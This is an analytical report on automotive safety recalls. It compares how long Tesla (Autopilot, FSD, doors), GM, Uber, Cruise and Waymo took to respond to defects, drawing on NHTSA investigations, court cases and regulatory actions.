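NHTSA opened a second investigation on August 13, 2021, after 11 reports that Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 crashes included 14 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

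The strongest evidence came from how long hazards were visible and how late drivers braked. In 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in front of it, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) put this at five seconds or more in 59 of them and over ten seconds in 19. In a larger group of 135 crashes, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's standard for paying attention, which suggests the standard was too weak.

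NHTSA accepted that carmakers' crash reporting differed and did not rest its case on a simple comparison of crash counts. Tesla's cars report crashes wirelessly, so Tesla will appear to have more crashes than carmakers that wait for customers to complain. But NHTSA also found that Tesla missed many crashes, because it largely received data only when an airbag or similar device fired, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Comparing designs, NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on drivers with a system that let them do a great deal. Autopilot also resisted a driver's small steering corrections and then switched its steering off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

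NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings starting on October 16, 2023. On December 5, almost 28 months after the investigation had opened, Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 vehicles. It reported the recall five working days later, on December 12. Tesla wrote that it was acting to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Its standing defence, as Insurance Journal (2024) summarised it, is that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

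The chronology in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) begins on the day NHTSA opened its investigation. It leaves out the deaths of Brown, Huang and Banner, and the NTSB's 2017 recommendations. The only field evidence Tesla listed was nine warranty claims that might be related, the earliest from July 2021. Measuring Tesla's time to recall from this document alone would therefore miss most of the history. But the file does not establish when, or whether, Tesla's safety staff concluded that drivers' inattention was a defect, whereas GM admitted that its staff knew about the defect in its cars.

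### What the update changed

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's update left both in place and added checks and warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sorted the changes by the problem each was supposed to fix.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may turn off the steering by accident and not notice, because cruise control continues | An optional setting turns both off together, so the car slows noticeably |
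| Autopilot works on roads that are not highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car can use a cabin camera |
| Warnings are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

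Tesla stated in the recall report that Autosteer was designed for controlled-access highways, unless it was working with a separate city-streets feature. The update still let drivers use Autosteer on other roads, but with more warnings. Tesla therefore partly followed the NTSB's second recommendation and largely did not act on the first.

### Nearly every car updated, but no proof that it worked

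The recall was very successful by the usual measure, the share of cars fixed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, as remedied by January 2026, far above the older American average of about 70 percent. But Tesla's first quarterly report, in May 2024, listed about 209,000 cars still without the update.

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ24009) into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cited 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, none with a recorded injury or death. These crashes fell into the same three groups as the earlier ones.

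| Type of crash | Before the recall (2018 to August 2023) | After the update (to April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hits something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car loses grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver turns off the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the remedy. When its engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. On cars already on the road, owners had to go into a menu to enable the setting that turned both functions off together, and they could disable it again even while driving. Tesla had also changed the closer monitoring after releasing it. And it had released separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turning lanes, problems that NHTSA had raised before the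 recall. The agency wanted to know why the recall did not include these updates, the same dispute it had had with Tesla in October 2021.

Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, reported that Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that once a car does the steering, people's minds wander even when their eyes are on the road, and no monitoring can force them to pay attention. If she is right, a stronger update of the same kind might not have been enough either, and the effective remedy would be to restrict where the system works.

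The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because a useful safety measure may not prevent every crash. A rough comparison of monthly crash counts is almost useless, though it seems to favour Tesla. In the last year or so of NHTSA's earlier data, there were about 17 crashes a month of these three types, compared with four or five a month in updated cars. But the later count was preliminary, many cars got the update partway through the period, some crash reports arrive months late, and the number of miles driven is missing.

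NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that would show whether the update prevents crashes, including weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without it, and asked whether Tesla had ever estimated how many crashes the new setting would prevent. Tesla sent its first answer on July 1, 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) confirms that no public version exists. Outsiders therefore know exactly how many vehicles have the update, but almost nothing about whether it works.

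The query appears to be still open after more than two and a half years, although NHTSA's target for such queries is eight months. In October 2025, CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* still listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems under investigation, and NHTSA does not seem to have published a closing notice since. In August 2026, Tesla recalled about 2.7 million cars in China to strengthen driver monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety* (2026). That recall suggests the matter was not settled in 2023, though it does not show that the American remedy was inadequate.

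### Quick updates for minor crashes, a slower recall for steering

Tesla moved much faster on Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets an owner call a parked car with a phone app. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025 after reports of crashes. Tesla sent out two updates on January 15, two more later that month and a fifth on February 6. These made the car better at detecting when snow or condensation had blocked a camera, and at responding to moving gates. Tesla sent out a sixth update in November.

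NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon feature in April 2026 without a recall. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had found 97 crashes among the 159 incidents, almost all with minor damage and none with injuries. Software updates helped, but NHTSA said it closed the case because incidents were rare and mild, and added that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) noted that Tesla did not immediately comment.

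Tesla acts fastest when, as in this case, the fixes are cheap, improve the product, and don't require it to declare a safety defect. With Autopilot, stricter monitoring made the product more annoying to use, and the recall contradicted Tesla's position that inattentive drivers were to blame. These drawbacks, rather than the cost of sending software, probably slowed Tesla down, though no public document records Tesla weighing them.

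The power steering case falls between the two. Owners of 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that the steering suddenly became heavy or that they lost control of it. NHTSA began investigating in July 2023 and moved to the more detailed stage early in 2024. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025, about a year and a half after the investigation began. The problem was partly in the hardware, where voltage irregularities and stress were damaging circuit boards, but Tesla addressed it with software.

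Quartz reported that Tesla maintained the recall was not a response to the federal investigation. NHTSA cited the recall when it closed the case in 2026, but Tesla could still have found the fault through its own work while the agency was studying it. The 18 months are an upper limit on how long Tesla took after the investigation opened. The time between Tesla's discovery of the cause and the recall cannot be calculated, because the public record does not date the discovery.

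### Doors that would not open

Most Tesla doors open electrically, and a crash can cut the power. Each car also has mechanical releases, but these can be hard to find, particularly in the back seats and in a burning car. Warnings about the doors go back further than those in any of Tesla's software cases.

Bloomberg reported that people told Musk about possible safety problems while Tesla was developing the Model 3, but that he insisted on electric doors, with the manual release as his answer to a loss of power. Tesla was building the Model 3 by July 2017, so that warning came at least nine years before the recall in China. The account carries less weight than GM's admissions because it rests on Bloomberg's reporting rather than on an inquiry that could compel witnesses. It is still important because it suggests that Tesla's most senior decision-maker knew of the hazard, whereas the inquiry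 at GM cleared the chief executive.

Later warnings are easier to document. NHTSA has received more than 140 complaints since 2018 about Tesla doors that stuck or otherwise malfunctioned, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In aftermath of Tesla crashes, regulators to scrutinize electronic doors* (2026). One owner, Kevin Clouse of Georgia, said he climbed into the back of his burning Model 3 in 2023 and broke a window with his legs. *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles* (Hull, 2025) reported that he had petitioned NHTSA for an investigation, which covers about 179,000 cars. The agency had already opened a separate investigation into the Model Y in September 2025, after parents could not reopen the doors to reach children inside. Four of them broke a window, according to NHTSA.

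Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths over a decade in a dozen incidents where occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a crashed and burning Tesla. Some of those people may already have had fatal injuries from the crash, but in several cases people survived the impact and then died or were seriously injured in the fire. Families of two of the three people killed in a Cybertruck in Piedmont, California, in November 2024 have sued Tesla over the doors. Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, said the company takes safety incidents seriously, according to CBT News' *NHTSA opens probe into Tesla Model Y door handle failures*. FOX 29's *NHTSA investigating Tesla Model 3 door releases following complaints* reported that Tesla was redesigning the handles by November 2025.

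The recall came in China on August 21, 2026, and covered about 2.98 million Teslas along with cars from several Chinese manufacturers. Tesla is to update the software so that the windows go down automatically after a crash, and to attach labels showing where the emergency releases are. The update should help in some crashes, but the windows are electric too, so they have to open before the power fails. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety said the remedy should instead put the electric and mechanical releases in the same handle. That would require new parts in millions of cars.

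On the day of the Chinese recall, NHTSA said no carmaker had told it of plans for a similar one in the United States, according to eWeek's *Tesla, Rivals Recall 4.3M Cars in China Over Electronic Door Handle Safety* (2026). In July NHTSA had agreed to consider a new federal standard for door releases, but a rule can take years. Brooks expected an American recall to follow, because manufacturers usually carry remedies from one country to the next. Regulation seems to explain the difference between the countries, since Tesla had the same doors, and presumably much the same knowledge, in both. China had already moved to ban hidden electric handles from 2027 after fatal fires in cars made by Xiaomi, and its recall covered a group of manufacturers at once.

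### Full Self-Driving and the late crash reports

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does more than Autopilot and can handle city streets, but the human driver remains responsible. Two NHTSA investigations of the system are the most serious for Tesla.

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. Tesla's system relies on cameras alone, so its software has to detect when a camera's view is poor and warn the driver in time. By March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes and one death to the problem, and it moved the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the agency also suspected Tesla of under-reporting such crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a further request for data, shows that the investigation was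 still active in July 2026.

The death occurred on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024. NHTSA (2026) dates Tesla's work on the software that detects blinded cameras to the next day. If the crash prompted that work, Tesla responded soon after filing the report but long after the crash. NHTSA has asked for the timing and purpose of the updates, and the answer matters a good deal for judging how quickly Tesla responded.

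The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights or turning into the wrong lane. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Several incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, where Tesla had already taken action. That repair was quick, but narrow if the same fault could occur at other junctions. NHTSA and Tesla were still meeting about the case in spring 2026, and it does not seem to have led to a recall so far.

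Tesla's broader defence is that Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than human drivers. Senators wanted proof of that claim, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Such figures call for caution because, according to NHTSA's work on Autopilot, Tesla has usually counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired. Evidence from individual crashes is also mixed. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported that the driver in a fatal Texas crash in June 2026 had overridden the system. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's partly redacted report on a fatal New Jersey crash that August marks driver assistance as engaged.

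All of these investigations depend on Tesla reporting crashes on time. Since 2021 a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Reports are usually due within days of the manufacturer learning of the crash. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query because many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that the fault had been fixed. NHTSA (2025) set out to check that explanation and to find out whether any reports were still missing. The agency does not appear to have published a result.

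Tesla's explanation may well be correct, and a late report doesn't prove concealment. But a data fault that delays bad news harms the regulator just as a deliberate delay would, and it gives the company less reason to hurry. GM's lawyers and engineers had the evidence in separate files. Tesla has far more data from its cars than GM ever had about the Cobalt, so it should be able to spot a pattern of crashes much sooner, and the audit is about whether the regulator can too.

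### The Benavides verdict

A jury has now awarded damages over one Autopilot crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

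In August 2025 the jury in Miami held Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car, in 2019 or today, would have prevented the crash. The jury assigned most of the blame to the driver, whose fault was not really in dispute. The two sides disagreed about whether Tesla had also contributed by letting people use Autopilot on such a road and encouraging them to trust it too much. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told jurors that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. NHTSA had made much the same criticism of the name the year before.

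The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which a specialist working for them recovered from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there. The verdict does not settle which account is right, and nobody can tell how much of the punitive award reflects the missing data rather than the design or the marketing. The case does show that a lawsuit can add evidence gathered outside the company to a regulator's file. NHTSA relied heavily on logs, videos and crash descriptions from Tesla, while the plaintiffs had their own specialist examine the car.

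Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla had objected, among other things, to the use at trial of Musk's public claims about Autopilot. It had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

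The award for this one crash exceeds NHTSA's maximum fine of about $139 million. Judged by the amounts alone, lawsuits look like the stronger incentive. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash. It cannot have caused the Autopilot recall, which came 20 months before it, although the threat of such verdicts may have contributed.

Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups and three states. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages should not be awarded when the driver was mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA found Tesla's checks on drivers weak compared with those of its rivals, which counts somewhat against the Chamber's argument, but it made that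 comparison after the 2019 crash.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

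## Firms facing similar failures: the 2014 fire recalls and the driverless-car operators

GM's ignition switch and Tesla's Autopilot had different kinds of fault, and the companies dealt with them in different years and under different pressures. Any of these differences could explain why one company responded more slowly than the other. A matched comparison narrows the possible explanations by using cases in which the hazard, the period or the rules were roughly the same, which makes differences in the companies' responses easier to see.

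In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the logic of comparing similar cases as the "method of difference". If two cases are alike in every circumstance but one, and an effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. Real companies always differ in several circumstances, so even a good match leaves a few possible explanations. If the match is poor, a difference in repairs or local law can be mistaken for a difference in the companies' character.

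### Two fire recalls in the same month

In January 2014, Tesla and GM each recalled a product because it might catch fire. Nusca (2014), in *Why the Tesla recall matters*, reported that the recalls covered 29,000 Model S charging adapters and 370,000 GM pickup trucks, and that there were at least eight known truck fires.

Tesla's adapter connected the car to a high-power household socket and could overheat if the socket was damaged or badly wired. Tesla sent the cars software that reduced the charging current when it detected a problem, and then mailed owners a replacement adapter. In GM's trucks, a software fault could overheat parts of the exhaust while the engine idled. GM also fixed the problem with new software, but owners had to take their trucks to a dealer to have it installed. GM advised them not to leave the engine idling unattended until then.

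The two recalls are closely comparable because they involved the same hazard, month and federal rules, and both companies relied on software. They differed mainly in how the software reached the vehicles. Tesla could update a parked car overnight, while GM needed hundreds of thousands of owners to make appointments. If the truck owners had responded at the older average rate of about 70 percent, some 110,000 trucks would still have had the old software 18 months later. Owners of new vehicles usually respond at a higher rate, but one still below that of a wireless update.

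The two recalls provide little evidence about either company's willingness to act, because the way a fix is delivered matters only after a company has decided on a recall. Both companies decided at about the same time. Comparing their willingness would require knowing when each became aware of its defect. Tesla's advantage in delivery was also incomplete, since the software lowered the risk but owners still had the old adapter until the new one arrived.

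Neither fire recall involved the ignition switch. GM's vice presidents decided on the ignition recall on January 31, weeks after the truck recall. Confusing the two GM recalls can give the false impression that Tesla fixed a deadly fault wirelessly while GM took a decade over the same sort of problem.

Comparing GM's own two recalls is more useful. GM recalled the trucks, which were 2014 models, less than a year after they went on sale. That same month, with the same recall procedure and dealers, it was still postponing a decision on cars it had sold since 2002. Neither general slowness nor the need for dealer visits can explain this difference. The way staff classified the faults probably explains more of it, because engineers could call a stalled Cobalt an inconvenience but nobody could say that about a burning truck.

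Public attention did not follow the size of the hazard either. Nusca, who was asking readers to go easier on electric cars, complained that Tesla's recall received far more coverage than GM's, which included more than ten times as many vehicles and followed known fires. His observation also counts against the idea that press scrutiny makes companies respond faster to greater dangers, since the press may focus on the company with the smaller hazard.

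### Uber stops testing after a death

Companies that run driverless cars are easier to compare with one another. They own their fleets, so they can park every car at once without having to persuade customers. They also cannot do as Tesla does and blame an inattentive owner.

Uber was the first driverless-car operator to have one of its cars kill someone. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the Uber employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone.

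The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path from scratch. When it finally detected that a collision was coming, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because false alarms made the cars brake needlessly. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

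Uber therefore knew about the relevant design choices, but not that they would combine in this way. It had also cut the staff in each car from two to one the previous autumn. The Information later reported that a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and that operators were poorly trained.

Uber stopped testing in every city within a day of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test eight days after the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family before the end of the month. It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car, lower speeds, no one-second delay and Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

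The crash did little to test Uber's openness with regulators, because no federal order yet required companies to report such crashes and the police were at the scene that night. Uber gave the NTSB data from the car. It filed no recall and paid no regulatory fine, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The employee behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

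Uber parked its test cars within a day of the crash, faster than any other company compared here, and no regulator forced it to. Stopping cost Uber little because a test fleet earns almost nothing, and a pedestrian's death made continuing very hard to defend. Its speed is therefore not evidence that it cared more about safety than its rivals, and its decisions before the crash suggest that it did not.

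### Cruise: a quick recall with the cars already parked

GM's subsidiary Cruise was already charging for driverless rides when it had its worst crash. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped briefly. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

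The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, contributed an analysis.

Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because she landed in the car's lane less than a second before the impact. The larger failure came after the impact, when the car tried to pull over. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

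Cruise's map had also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane, which compounded the first error. The car was already in that lane and had nowhere further to go, but it reached 7.7 miles per hour and stopped only when its wheel sensors gave conflicting readings. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and investigated before moving on.

Cruise reported the defect to NHTSA on November 2, a month after the crash, and recalled all 950 of its driving systems. It had written new software that would have kept the car stationary. This was much faster than General Motors' response to the ignition switch defect or Tesla's to Autopilot.

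However, Cruise had kept its cars on the road for three weeks with the old software. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no. Cruise stopped driverless service in other states only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permit on October 24. The company told NHTSA that it was pausing to rebuild public trust and that no new incident had prompted the decision.

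Cruise had already parked its driverless cars when it filed the recall, so the recall lost it almost no rides, and filing quickly is weak evidence that the company was willing to put safety first. Its decision on October 3 to keep driving is better evidence of its priorities, because stopping that day would have reduced its revenue and hurt its plans to expand.

### What Cruise left out

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned about the dragging. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood on the road that night. An engineer raised the car's second movement in a staff chat at 3:45 a.m., and two leadership meetings discussed it before 8 a.m. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing described it as "the biggest issue".

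Cruise's staff then briefed one agency after another without mentioning the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The engineer playing it had a poor internet connection, and in most of the meetings the video froze or went blank, but nobody explained what the officials had probably missed.

| Audience | What Cruise told them on October 3 | When they had the full story |
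|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Nothing about the dragging; that part of the video did not play | Video the same afternoon, but no written description until the 30-day report |
| California DMV | Nothing about the dragging; the two sides dispute what the video showed | Video on October 13 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing about the dragging in a phone call; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | October 19 |
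| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The video played properly, and officials asked about the dragging | October 3 |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | Cruise conceded that it had not told them |

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Early news reports had left out the Nissan and made it seem that the Cruise car had caused the whole crash. Vogt and his colleagues spent the night trying to correct this. "We are under siege", one vice president wrote. They were right about the Nissan, which made it easier to treat the crash as somebody else's fault. Publicity made Cruise act within hours, but it acted to protect its reputation.

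Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone meant to mislead regulators. It argued that a company hiding the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon or played it for city officials. But it also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report that Cruise submitted the day after the crash. NHTSA required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash, but the report omitted the dragging, and Cruise's ten-day report did not correct the omission.

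As at GM, a law firm working for Cruise found bad management but no deliberate deception, and Cruise later signed an agreement with prosecutors that went further than the firm's findings. Jenner & Block, which had investigated the ignition switch for GM, filed the Quinn Emanuel report on Cruise's behalf. But the argument for incompetence is stronger at Cruise than it was at GM. Cruise had left the accident reports mainly to a paralegal, and when it filed the incomplete ten-day report, NHTSA already had the video and Forbes had already published a story about the dragging, so omitting it concealed very little.

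Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself, so GM's ownership does not prove that Cruise had picked up GM's habits. Important facts took years to pass between departments at GM, whereas Cruise's senior managers learned of the key facts in its case within hours but did not pass them on.

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, according to Chapman (2024) in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, and Cruise also amended four crash reports that had lacked necessary details. The criminal fine was $500,000. The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

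Losing the permit harmed Cruise far more. The company laid off 24 percent of its staff that December, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, before Cruise had resumed driverless service for passengers.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has formally responded more quickly than GM or Tesla did, but the dangerous behaviour has returned after the company reported a fix.

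American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted other road users' behavior, this feature could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and prompt it to move.

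The first known event was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 cars had the fix by November 17, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo had therefore already repaired the cars when it decided on December 2 to conduct a recall, so the time to recall overstates how long the repair took.

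Waymo's chronology leaves out the outside pressure. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo about its fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided to issue a recall eight days later. It may have found the software fault without help, but outside pressure probably influenced its decision to call the fault a safety defect.

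The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, including once while a student was still crossing. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times. The district said Waymo refused and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo believed that its new software already handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

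If that was true, parking the cars might have made the streets slightly less safe. But the district was asking for a pause of only a few hours a day in one city. It had also told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have happened before every car had the fix, and a short pause would have given Waymo time to check.

A year later, on November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look into what caused the later incidents.

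The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was growing. If, hypothetically, there were 10 incidents in those two months and 12 in the next ten months, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than three-quarters. A fair judgement needs the real numbers, preferably as a share of all the stopped buses that Waymo's cars met.

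Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. It also suggests that citations continued for some time after the November 2025 fix.

Waymo did better than Cruise at reporting one crash promptly. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The case is fairly similar to Cruise's, since both involved a driverless taxi, an injured pedestrian and the same federal reporting order. These dates show that Waymo was prompt, but not whether its first account was complete.

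### Waymo's cars return to closed freeway lanes

Waymo was more willing to stop driving on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and a safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

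Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it decided on a recall on June 8, began updating the cars on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. All 3,871 vehicles had the software by June 29. The process took 79 days from the first event in Phoenix, and nobody appears to have forced the company to stop driving. On the first four of the five dates, Waymo's record is about as good as any in the industry.

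Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company sent out another update to keep cars away from such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed for construction. Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past police who were slowing traffic.

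California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company was working with the state to resume and stressed that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

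Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars not staying stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

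In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars made the same mistake. In the autumn it kept operating through eight incidents over five weeks. Perhaps its managers saw each one as left over from a problem they had already solved. If so, the recall already on file made the new warnings easier to discount.

Waymo also cites its overall record, which it says includes 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A good overall record is a reason not to ban the cars altogether, but it is a poor answer to a specific defect, because safe driving elsewhere does not protect a road worker behind the cones. A ban limited to freeways dealt with the hazard and left most of Waymo's service running.

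### Why permits worked faster than fines

California suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash and restricted Waymo two days after the last cluster of incidents. NHTSA investigated for almost 28 months to get the first Autopilot recall. The agencies had different evidence and different powers. California can immediately withdraw the permission a driverless-taxi company needs to operate. Tesla's customers don't need a permit to use Autopilot, and NHTSA would have to defend a recall order in court.

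A suspended operator earns nothing until it satisfies the regulator, so it has a strong reason to finish the repair, whereas a carmaker can normally keep selling cars while it disputes a defect. After California acted, both Cruise and Waymo also stopped operating in places outside the state's authority, which suggests that they feared losing the trust of other regulators and passengers.

A regulator with this much power could encourage companies to hide bad news. California partly avoided this by punishing Cruise for what it had left out as well as for how its car had behaved, which makes honesty safer for a company that expects to be caught. The DMV found out about the dragging because officials elsewhere had seen a working copy of the video. If a poor connection had disrupted their viewing too, the DMV might have found out later.

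### The five dates compared

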